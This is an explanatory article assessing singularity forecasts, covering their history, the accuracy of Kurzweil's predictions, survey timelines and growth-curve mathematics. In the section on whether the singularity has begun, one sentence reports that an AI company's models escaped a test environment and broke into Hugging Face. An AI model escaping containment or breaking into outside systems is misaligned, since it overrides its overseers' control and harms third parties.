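# Criticisms of technological singularity forecasts: overconfidence, underestimated dangers and research without ethical limits

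## What is a singularity forecast, and who has made one?

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which technology changes too fast for humans to foresee or control. In most versions, computers become more intelligent than people and take over the work of inventing, so human brains no longer limit its pace. A singularity forecast is a claim that this will happen, usually with a date and a judgement about whether the outcome will be good or bad. Futurists who have made or defended such forecasts include mathematicians, roboticists, novelists and, more recently, the heads of some of the largest AI companies. Critics say these futurists are overconfident, play down the dangers and excuse research pursued without ethical limits.

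Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AGI might lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. In the July 2026 newspaper article *AI singularity explained*, Shivam notes that people usually treat AGI as a milestone that could come before the singularity. A machine could match people at everything and still need their help to improve itself.

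### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

This use of the word "singularity" dates from the 1950s. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by growing without limit. Later writers credit von Neumann with the remark, though Ulam did not say which of the two men chose the word. Ulam gave no date for the event and did not mention thinking machines.

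The British statistician Irving John Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would not need to invent anything else. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

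Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reproduces his short piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Science fiction writers had already met the problem, because an intelligible story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. In a 2001 interview that the entry also quotes, Vinge said that von Neumann had imagined technology growing too advanced to understand, whereas he himself saw the cause as the creation of something smarter than a human.

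Ten years after writing in *Omni*, Vinge (1993) gave dates in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The paper named four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Progress in chips would then level off early in the new century, and no runaway would occur. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept to the same dates.

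In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on the computing power needed to match the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer needs about 1 billion instructions per second to match it. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected the biggest supercomputers to reach this speed within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would spend tens of millions of dollars on imitating one person, so he estimated when the same computing power would cost about $1,000, and arrived at the 2020s.

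Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, brought these ideas to a general audience. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), defines the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He derives its date from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each new technology speeds up the next. He gives the year as 2045 on the book's website. He predicts human-level AI in 2029, a date he told Science Friday he had first published in 1999. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both years, according to a review on the legal site JD Supra.

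| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What should arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Before the end of the twentieth century |
| Moravec | 1988 | Hardware for a humanlike computer, if the trend held | Before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer, by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Moravec | 1995 | Robots as smart as people | By 2040 |
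| Moravec | 1998 | Hardware for humanlike robots in cheap machines | The 2020s |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | AGI | By 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |

These dates refer to different events. Two of Moravec's three rows concern only hardware, and a computer fast enough to run a humanlike program is of little use until someone writes the program. (The 2040 date for the robots comes from a 1995 magazine interview archived by Elon University.) Vinge's window is for minds better than human ones, while Kurzweil puts the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, has questioned why Kurzweil singles out 2045. He chose it as the point when new hardware becomes a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, but AI Impacts sees no reason why the upheavals he predicts for the early 2030s would not already count as a profound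 transformation.

### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the forecasts into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The first school is accelerating change, and its main advocate is Kurzweil. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will underestimate the change. In the strong version, progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

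Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent. The standard example is chess, where you must play as well as a champion program to know where it will move. Vinge had more than speed in mind. He considered a human-like mind running a million times faster only "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight.

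The third school, the intelligence explosion, comes from Good, and Yudkowsky placed himself in it. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

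Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims do not. Suppose a forecaster expects smarter-than-human AI before 2050 and also predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, the prediction for 2099 is worthless, since nobody can predict what the smarter minds then in charge will do. If the strong explosion claim is true, the curve gives the wrong dates, because research will speed up once machines do it. The other two schools also conflict with each other, because the claim that intelligence will keep rising up to physical limits is a prediction about a period that Vinge's followers call unpredictable.

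Kurzweil's account combines all three ideas. He takes his date from a smooth curve. His mechanism is a machine intelligence that can access its own design and improve it in faster and faster cycles, and he places the singularity at the point where unenhanced human intelligence can no longer follow. By 2024 he had added a fourth element, describing the singularity to TIME as the moment when people merge with AI through links between brain and computer. Critics therefore need to specify which part they dispute. Evidence that exponential trends flatten out weakens Kurzweil's date but not Good's argument, which never relied on a smooth trend.

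Some of the criticism has had no such target. Yudkowsky complained of another meaning of "singularity", which he named "apocalyptism". Outsiders who use the word this way say that futurists believe something huge but unspecified is about to happen to the world, and that they have founded a religion for computer enthusiasts. He was equally critical of an old definition from the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists around the philosopher Max More. They defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky objected that the definition comes with no argument and that nothing follows from it.

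### The four claims in a typical forecast

A complete singularity forecast makes four claims: the singularity will happen, it will happen soon, it will be good, and research towards it should not or cannot be stopped. These claims are largely independent, and so are the objections to them. The criticism of overconfidence applies to the first two claims, underestimated danger to the third, and research without ethical limits to the fourth.

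The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle have questioned whether the singularity will happen at all. Vinge cited both in 1993 as respected opponents of the idea that machines can think. More recently, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, have objected that there is "no single ladder" of intelligence on which machines could overtake people. They argue that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

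Critics can accept the first claim and still dispute the second. Before 1993, the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising superhuman machines within thirty years. Vinge partly accepted the criticism and gave calendar years instead of a moving interval, so readers can now check his forecast.

The futurists themselves disagree about the third claim. Kurzweil is an optimist. Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes and thought it might not be the most frightening one. Moravec, in the 1995 interview, expected robots to "render us extinct in our present form" and called this the best thing people could hope for, which shows how much calling an outcome good depends on whom it is good for. The best-known critic on this point is Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He took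 the futurists' technical predictions seriously and concluded in 2000 that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies, which he called relinquishment.

Joy's proposal conflicts with the fourth claim, which comes in two forms. Good's opening sentence implies that people *should not* stop, since their survival depends on the machine. Vinge argued that they *cannot* stop, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He still thought people could choose the conditions under which the process starts. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation, had rejected the first form in 1976. He argued that people ought not to give some tasks to computers even if computers can do them, so his objection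 doesn't depend on the forecasts of the machines' abilities being wrong.

### Has the singularity already begun?

Since 2025 some futurists have moved from predicting the singularity to announcing it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. Shivam reports that in it Altman described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system rewriting its own code completely autonomously. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, posted on 22 July that "We are in the Singularity". In a podcast released three days later, Altman said that "we're now, like, in the singularity" and that he expected it to be "hugely positive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity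 has arrived* (2026). That week OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Most of the researchers whom journalists then asked said no. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman" (TechCentral, 2026). Russell pointed out that Altman himself did not expect AI to take over a large share of the company's research until about March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning from experience. The Week quotes him comparing them to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. The cognitive scientist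 Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. He does not expect a singularity this decade, and he disagrees that the technology is beyond control, since people could still shut it off. The exception was James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, who agreed with Altman and took the Hugging Face break-in as proof that AI had "slipped from our control".

Much of this dispute arises because people use "singularity" to mean different things. Hardly anyone in the exchange denies that change is accelerating, but if that is all the word means, there is no threshold to cross. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so no point on its curve differs in kind from any other. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made the same observation in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He said that the curve looks impossibly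 steep ahead and flat behind from anywhere on it, so feeling that we are at a turning point isn't evidence that we are.

A singularity in the sense of an event horizon is no easier to detect. Bostrom compared crossing it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller passes the boundary without noticing. If the word is used in this sense, neither Altman nor his critics could show that they were right, at least for now.

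The intelligence explosion is different, because researchers can in principle check whether AI systems are designing their own successors. Russell and Yampolskiy appear to hold Altman to something like this standard, and Marcus sets a higher one. He cites Good and takes the singularity to mean a step beyond AGI, to machines that can do anything an expert can and much more. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, doubts that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are significant, because programmers have used tools to make better tools since the first compilers, which translate human-readable code into instructions a machine can run.

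People who share a definition can still disagree about whether it has been met. TechCentral put the question to two South African experts, the financier Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, who both accept recursive self-improvement as the test. Sidley says that it has started and that no regulation will stop it now. Rosman would not confidently say so. The best evidence for Sidley's view is a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. But designing a successor also requires decisions about its architecture, training data and evaluation, and Anthropic itself says that large gaps remain in its models' judgement about which goals to pursue. The figure is therefore better evidence of rapid automation than of recursive self-improvement. Rosman adds that the companies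 will at first hold most of the relevant evidence, so outsiders will depend partly on what they choose to disclose.

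## How accurate have the forecasts been, and why might they be overconfident?

Few of the forecast dates have passed, and the record so far is mixed. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century failed, but he had called it only "more probable than not". A forecaster who gives slightly better than even odds should expect to be wrong almost half the time, so one miss is weak evidence of overconfidence.

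Moravec did better with his 1988 forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike computing power before 2010. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) reports that by 2010 IBM's Roadrunner was sustaining more than 1,000 trillion calculations per second, and that a $1,000 personal computer with a good graphics card could reach about a trillion. Moravec had estimated 100 trillion for the brain, which at the personal computer's price would have cost about $100,000 on paper. The comparison is rough, because Moravec counted instructions, which are not the same unit as a graphics card's calculations. By Moravec's measure the hardware seems to have arrived on time, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is 200 times Moravec's, and by that measure even the hardware was late.

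Vinge forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not come before 2005, but that was the easier half of the forecast. The other half could still come true by the end of 2030.

### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil has given critics much more to check. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in detail, including computers in people's earrings. After 2009, he counted 147 predictions for that year and graded 115 of them, or 78 per cent, as entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two. Together, these two groups made up 86 per cent of the predictions. He graded 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

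Even the number of predictions is open to dispute. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes another of his self-assessments, in which he graded 108 predictions from the same book and rated 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked other people to grade them.

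*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results, and a companion post of the same title describes the method. Armstrong recruited nine volunteers on the forums LessWrong and Reddit. They worked through the statements in random order, rated each on a five-point scale from true to false, and made 531 assessments in total. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, so a prediction counted as true if it held by 2011. He also told the graders not to mark a prediction down for being trivial, but to give ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

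The volunteers rated 27 per cent of the statements true, 15 per cent weakly true, 14 per cent weakly false and 32 per cent false. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly, but its result is less reliable because its members chose which statements to grade.

| Grading | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
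| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The volunteers' percentages are shares of all the assessments they made, and rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100.)

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and those of his graders comes from how broadly he defines his terms. He predicted that most portable computers in 2009 would have no keyboard. When he wrote that, "portable computer" meant a laptop, and laptops still had keyboards in 2009. Kurzweil graded the prediction correct by counting music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. He pointed out that his full sentence described devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions. That is a fair reason to count phones, but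 an ordinary digital camera does none of those things.

He was also generous with partial credit. He had predicted that people would create most text by dictating to speech-recognition software. He concedes that this did not happen, but he graded the prediction partially correct because dictation apps had become popular on phones in December 2009. A grader following Armstrong's instructions would almost certainly call it false.

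Kurzweil was generous in grading his predictions about computers with the capacity of a brain. He had predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's hardware capacity, which he put at 20 petaflops, or 20,000 trillion calculations per second. He graded this essentially correct because IBM was building a machine of that speed for 2012. He graded as correct a similar prediction that people would link idle computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a brain. Yet the most powerful such project he named, Folding@home, ran at 3.874 petaflops, less than a fifth of his threshold. He also cited an estimate of 20 to 100 petaflops for Google, but Google's servers were not idle computers on the internet.

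Alex Knapp, a journalist at Forbes, found most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong, according to The New Atlantis, which singled out the forecast of continued economic expansion because the decade ended in a severe recession. Kurzweil graded a version of this forecast correct because it allowed for "occasional corrections" and the American economy had grown 21 per cent in real terms over the decade. That figure is accurate, but the table he printed with it also shows that real output per person was lower in 2009 than in 2005, which fits poorly with "continuous expansion".

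Kurzweil's more general defence of his near misses is that his critics expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince judges in conversation that it is human. If a computer failed in 2029 and passed in 2033, Kapor would win, but Kurzweil says that his own vision of the future would still be the correct one.

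This is a good answer to anyone who says that machines will never pass, but it doesn't help much if someone wants to use the date. Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, so he can't treat an error of a few years in his own forecasts as unimportant.

The outside gradings have faults too. Splitting one prediction into several can raise or lower the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of the graders, commenting under Armstrong's results, marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil earned a point for predicting that local roads would not change. Splitting can also turn one mistake into four if three other statements depend on it. Another commenter suggested that the graders might not have known about new products. They could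 have corrected some of their marks using Kurzweil's long report, which lists many products.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what score an ordinary well-informed person would get. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But there is no clear way to calculate chance for such predictions, and many of them succeed or fail together because they all depend on faster computers. The gradings are therefore better evidence of how well Kurzweil judges his own record than of how his skill compares with other people's.

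Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, and marked all five false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, including a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch and phone calls with three-dimensional images. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

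Kurzweil may have predicted the right developments but expected them too early. In that case, more of his predictions for 2019 should come true over time, and some already have. In about 2020, a commenter on the 2013 results noted that there was still no sign of nanotube chips, but that machine translation and live captioning had become usable within the previous few years. Other changes came for reasons unrelated to his theory. He predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but became true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

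### What 95 predictions have in common

A single forecaster may be unusually careless or unlucky, so Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at the whole field in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 were about when it would reach roughly human level. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. He classed 62 as expert predictions and 33 as the work of journalists, writers and other amateurs.

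The experts disagreed widely, and their dates often differed by fifty years. But Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster when they measured how far ahead each person had placed human-level AI. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The expert and non-expert distributions looked almost identical to each other and to the distribution of 15 predictions that had already failed. Most of those failed predictions came from before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s.

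One explanation for the cluster is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody will prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer this range, which seems right, since about two-thirds of the expert dates lie outside it. The resemblance to the failed predictions is also less damning than it looks. A forecast can fail only after its date has passed, so a collection of failures will contain few distant dates.

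Critics sometimes overstate how directly the study supports the charge of overconfidence. Measuring overconfidence requires knowing how sure each forecaster was, and Armstrong's method discarded that information when it turned ranges into single years. The study does show that most of the forecasters must be wrong, since their dates are decades apart, and that experts did not visibly agree more closely than non-experts. Anyone who is very confident in one of these dates needs a reason to think their method is better than the others.

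Armstrong and Sotala also explained why expertise might not help. Experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Doctors and chess players can get this feedback, but people predicting human-level AI can't, because it has never arrived. Many forecasters assume that AI needs only what Armstrong and Sotala call grind, meaning hard work and money, which people can schedule reasonably well. If AI also needs new insights, the date becomes much harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, even though they know exactly what has to be proved.

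### Death, religion and money

Some critics suspect that forecasters' hopes make them overconfident. The best-known version of this criticism is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, formulated it in 2007, influenced by Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. The suspicion is easy to understand in the case of Kurzweil, who has co-written two books on health, one of them subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, and expects medicine to advance exponentially now that it works with genetic information.

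Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected date of death, so they rejected the law. Their test refutes the law as Kelly stated it. But someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing would rather it arrived twenty years before their expected death than just in time, and the test would not count such a prediction as a match. A looser kind of wishful thinking could still be at work, though this study gives no evidence for it.

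Other critics compare the singularity to religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil repeat a pattern from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a perfect world replaces a corrupt one and people enter it in new bodies. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray places Kurzweil's hopes in a history of people looking to science for the immortality that religion used to promise. The science journalist John Horgan has called the singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision.

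In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors argue that this belief is fideistic, or based on faith, because believers have not produced a rigorous argument to justify it. This is the most useful of the religious criticisms, because a futurist can answer it by producing the argument. Geraci's comparison might be entirely accurate and still leave open whether the machines will arrive, since people can hope for something in a religious way and be right that it is coming.

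One possible explanation for overconfidence is commercial, since some forecasters have businesses that depend on their forecasts. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course and $25,000 for a ten-week one on exponential technologies. IEEE Spectrum observed that such enterprises "ride on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision". When Kurzweil graded his own predictions, his evidence of success included a dictation app from a company that grew out of his first major company, and an e-book reader that another of his companies was launching. Executives of AI companies also have an interest in announcing the singularity, because it makes their products sound historic.

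Financial incentives can also encourage accuracy. Kurzweil says he collected data on technology to time his own inventions, and an inventor who misjudges the timing loses his investment. A seller of courses has less reason to worry about being wrong, because customers pay long before the predicted date.

Futurists reply to these explanations that a motive does not refute an argument. Whether Moravec counted the retina's calculations correctly does not depend on whether he hopes to live in a robot. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that readers judge a non-expert's forecast as if they did not know who made it, and ask whether they would find it more convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, an American terrorist who opposed technology. Sceptics have motives too. A commenter under Armstrong's results suggested that people are pessimistic about the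 future because pessimism protects them from disappointment and from looking foolish in front of their friends.

The reply is sound when the forecaster has given an argument that others can check, but it is weaker when the forecast rests on personal judgement, because anything that might bias that judgement is then relevant. Armstrong and Sotala found that some predictions rest only on the predictor's feelings. Kurzweil's forecasts rest partly on data about computer speed, which readers can check whatever his hopes are. But his claims about how that speed will affect society depend on his judgement, as do the marks he gave his own forecasts.

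### When the sceptics were wrong

In the early decades of AI, sceptics had the better forecasting record. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised the field in the 1960s, predicted its progress more accurately than the researchers who founded it at Dartmouth College in 1956, although they knew far more about computers. This does not guarantee that later sceptics will be right.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that only a program with general intelligence would be able to beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might prefer to talk about poetry. Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, did so in 1997. Hofstadter doubted machine intelligence for decades. In a 2023 interview, after using the new language models, he said some of his core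 beliefs were collapsing and he feared machines would soon surpass people.

His change of mind is striking because he had little to gain from it, but it is still one person's judgement. Surveys of researchers moved in the same direction. In 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2060. A year later, in a survey of 2,778 researchers, the date was 2047. The estimate probably moved thirteen years in a single year because the earlier estimates were rough or because the new language models had surprised researchers.

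The wording of the question affected the answers even more than the year of the survey. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. The gap suggests that the respondents did not have a settled view.

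Sceptics are also harder to score than futurists, because "not soon" gives no date for checking the forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated forecasts, meant to dampen what he considered irrational exuberance about technology, and promised to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) is the second of these reviews. Brooks grades his own forecasts, as Kurzweil did, but he committed to a review schedule before he knew the results.

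Forecasts in 2026 still varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel of experts in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events. The institute counts a machine as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In a separate 2026 publication, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

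As of July 2026, about 1,800 people on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, put the arrival of "weakly general AI" in August 2028. About 1,900 put the first general AI system, which must pass a stricter test, in October 2032. Some of the gap between these dates and the expert panel's median of 2050 comes from different definitions, but nobody has measured how much. Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls between the two Metaculus dates, about two decades before the panel's.

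## Do past trends point to a singularity?

Many singularity forecasts extend a past trend. The kind of growth determines whether the trend leads to a singularity and whether it can be used to predict its date. The debate is mostly about exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and S-curves, which can look almost the same for a long time.

### Three growth curves

In exponential growth, a quantity N grows at a constant percentage rate r, so dN/dt = rN, where dN/dt is the speed at which N increases. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting value. Every doubling takes the same time, so the formula gives a finite number for every date, however distant.

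In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as N rises. The simplest case is dN/dt = cN², where the percentage rate is cN. This rate doubles whenever N doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10, the next 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. The solution is N = 1/(c(T − t)), which divides by zero at the date T. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives the general rule. If growth is proportional to N raised to some power, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date whenever that power is greater than 1. In exponential growth the power is exactly 1, so N stays finite at every date.

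An S-curve adds a ceiling K. The equation is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), and its solution is N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where m is the date at which N reaches half the ceiling. While N is small, the factor (1 − N/K) is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, this factor approaches zero and growth slows to a stop.

The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first grow by 2.5 per cent a year.

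| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve with a ceiling of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 39 | 2.7 | 40 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 12.2 | No value | 3.6 |

After 20 years the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 5 per cent, which is less than the error in most historical data. No one could tell from those 20 years alone whether the quantity would level off at 4 or keep growing for ever.

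Kurzweil thinks technology follows a fourth curve, the double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. This curve climbs extremely fast but, like an ordinary exponential, never reaches infinity. He also doubts that infinite knowledge is possible in a world with finite matter and energy. His mathematics therefore contains no singularity in the strict sense, and 2045 is only the date when he expects computing power to reach a level he chose.

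### A formula that reaches infinity in November 2026

The American historian Henry Adams made an early forecast of this kind. According to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, he derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended the law to human thought and in 1909 predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the coal figures alone could not have given him a date.

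In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois used a curve that does give one. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them to the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was only about 7 per cent. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026.

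Von Foerster and his colleagues chose a hyperbola because, they argued, people can communicate and so form coalitions. A larger population might then be better at overcoming natural dangers, and its growth rate would rise with its size. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows a population's growth because animals compete for food and space, an assumption that produces an S-curve. The economist Michael Kremer later built a model similar to von Foerster's, in which population and technology drive each other.

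In the formula, 1960 is 66.87 years before 2026.87. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. The other values in the table come from the same calculation, and the actual figures are rounded from United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
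| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Early October 2026 | About 1,700 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the forecast that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 looked too cautious. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the forecast's publication and its predicted date. The forecast curve then steepened, and population growth did not keep up. In October 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted that the date was a month away and "the world population remains finite".

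Writers date the failure differently. The essayist Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, places it in the 1960s, while the web article *End of the world in 2026?* says the population escaped its doomsday around 2000. Both are right, because the first date refers to the growth rate and the second to the size of the population. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and then fell. The formula implied a rate of only 1.5 per cent in 1960, but 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The implied rate overtook the actual rate during the 1970s, and the formula's population took about another twenty years to catch up with the actual population.

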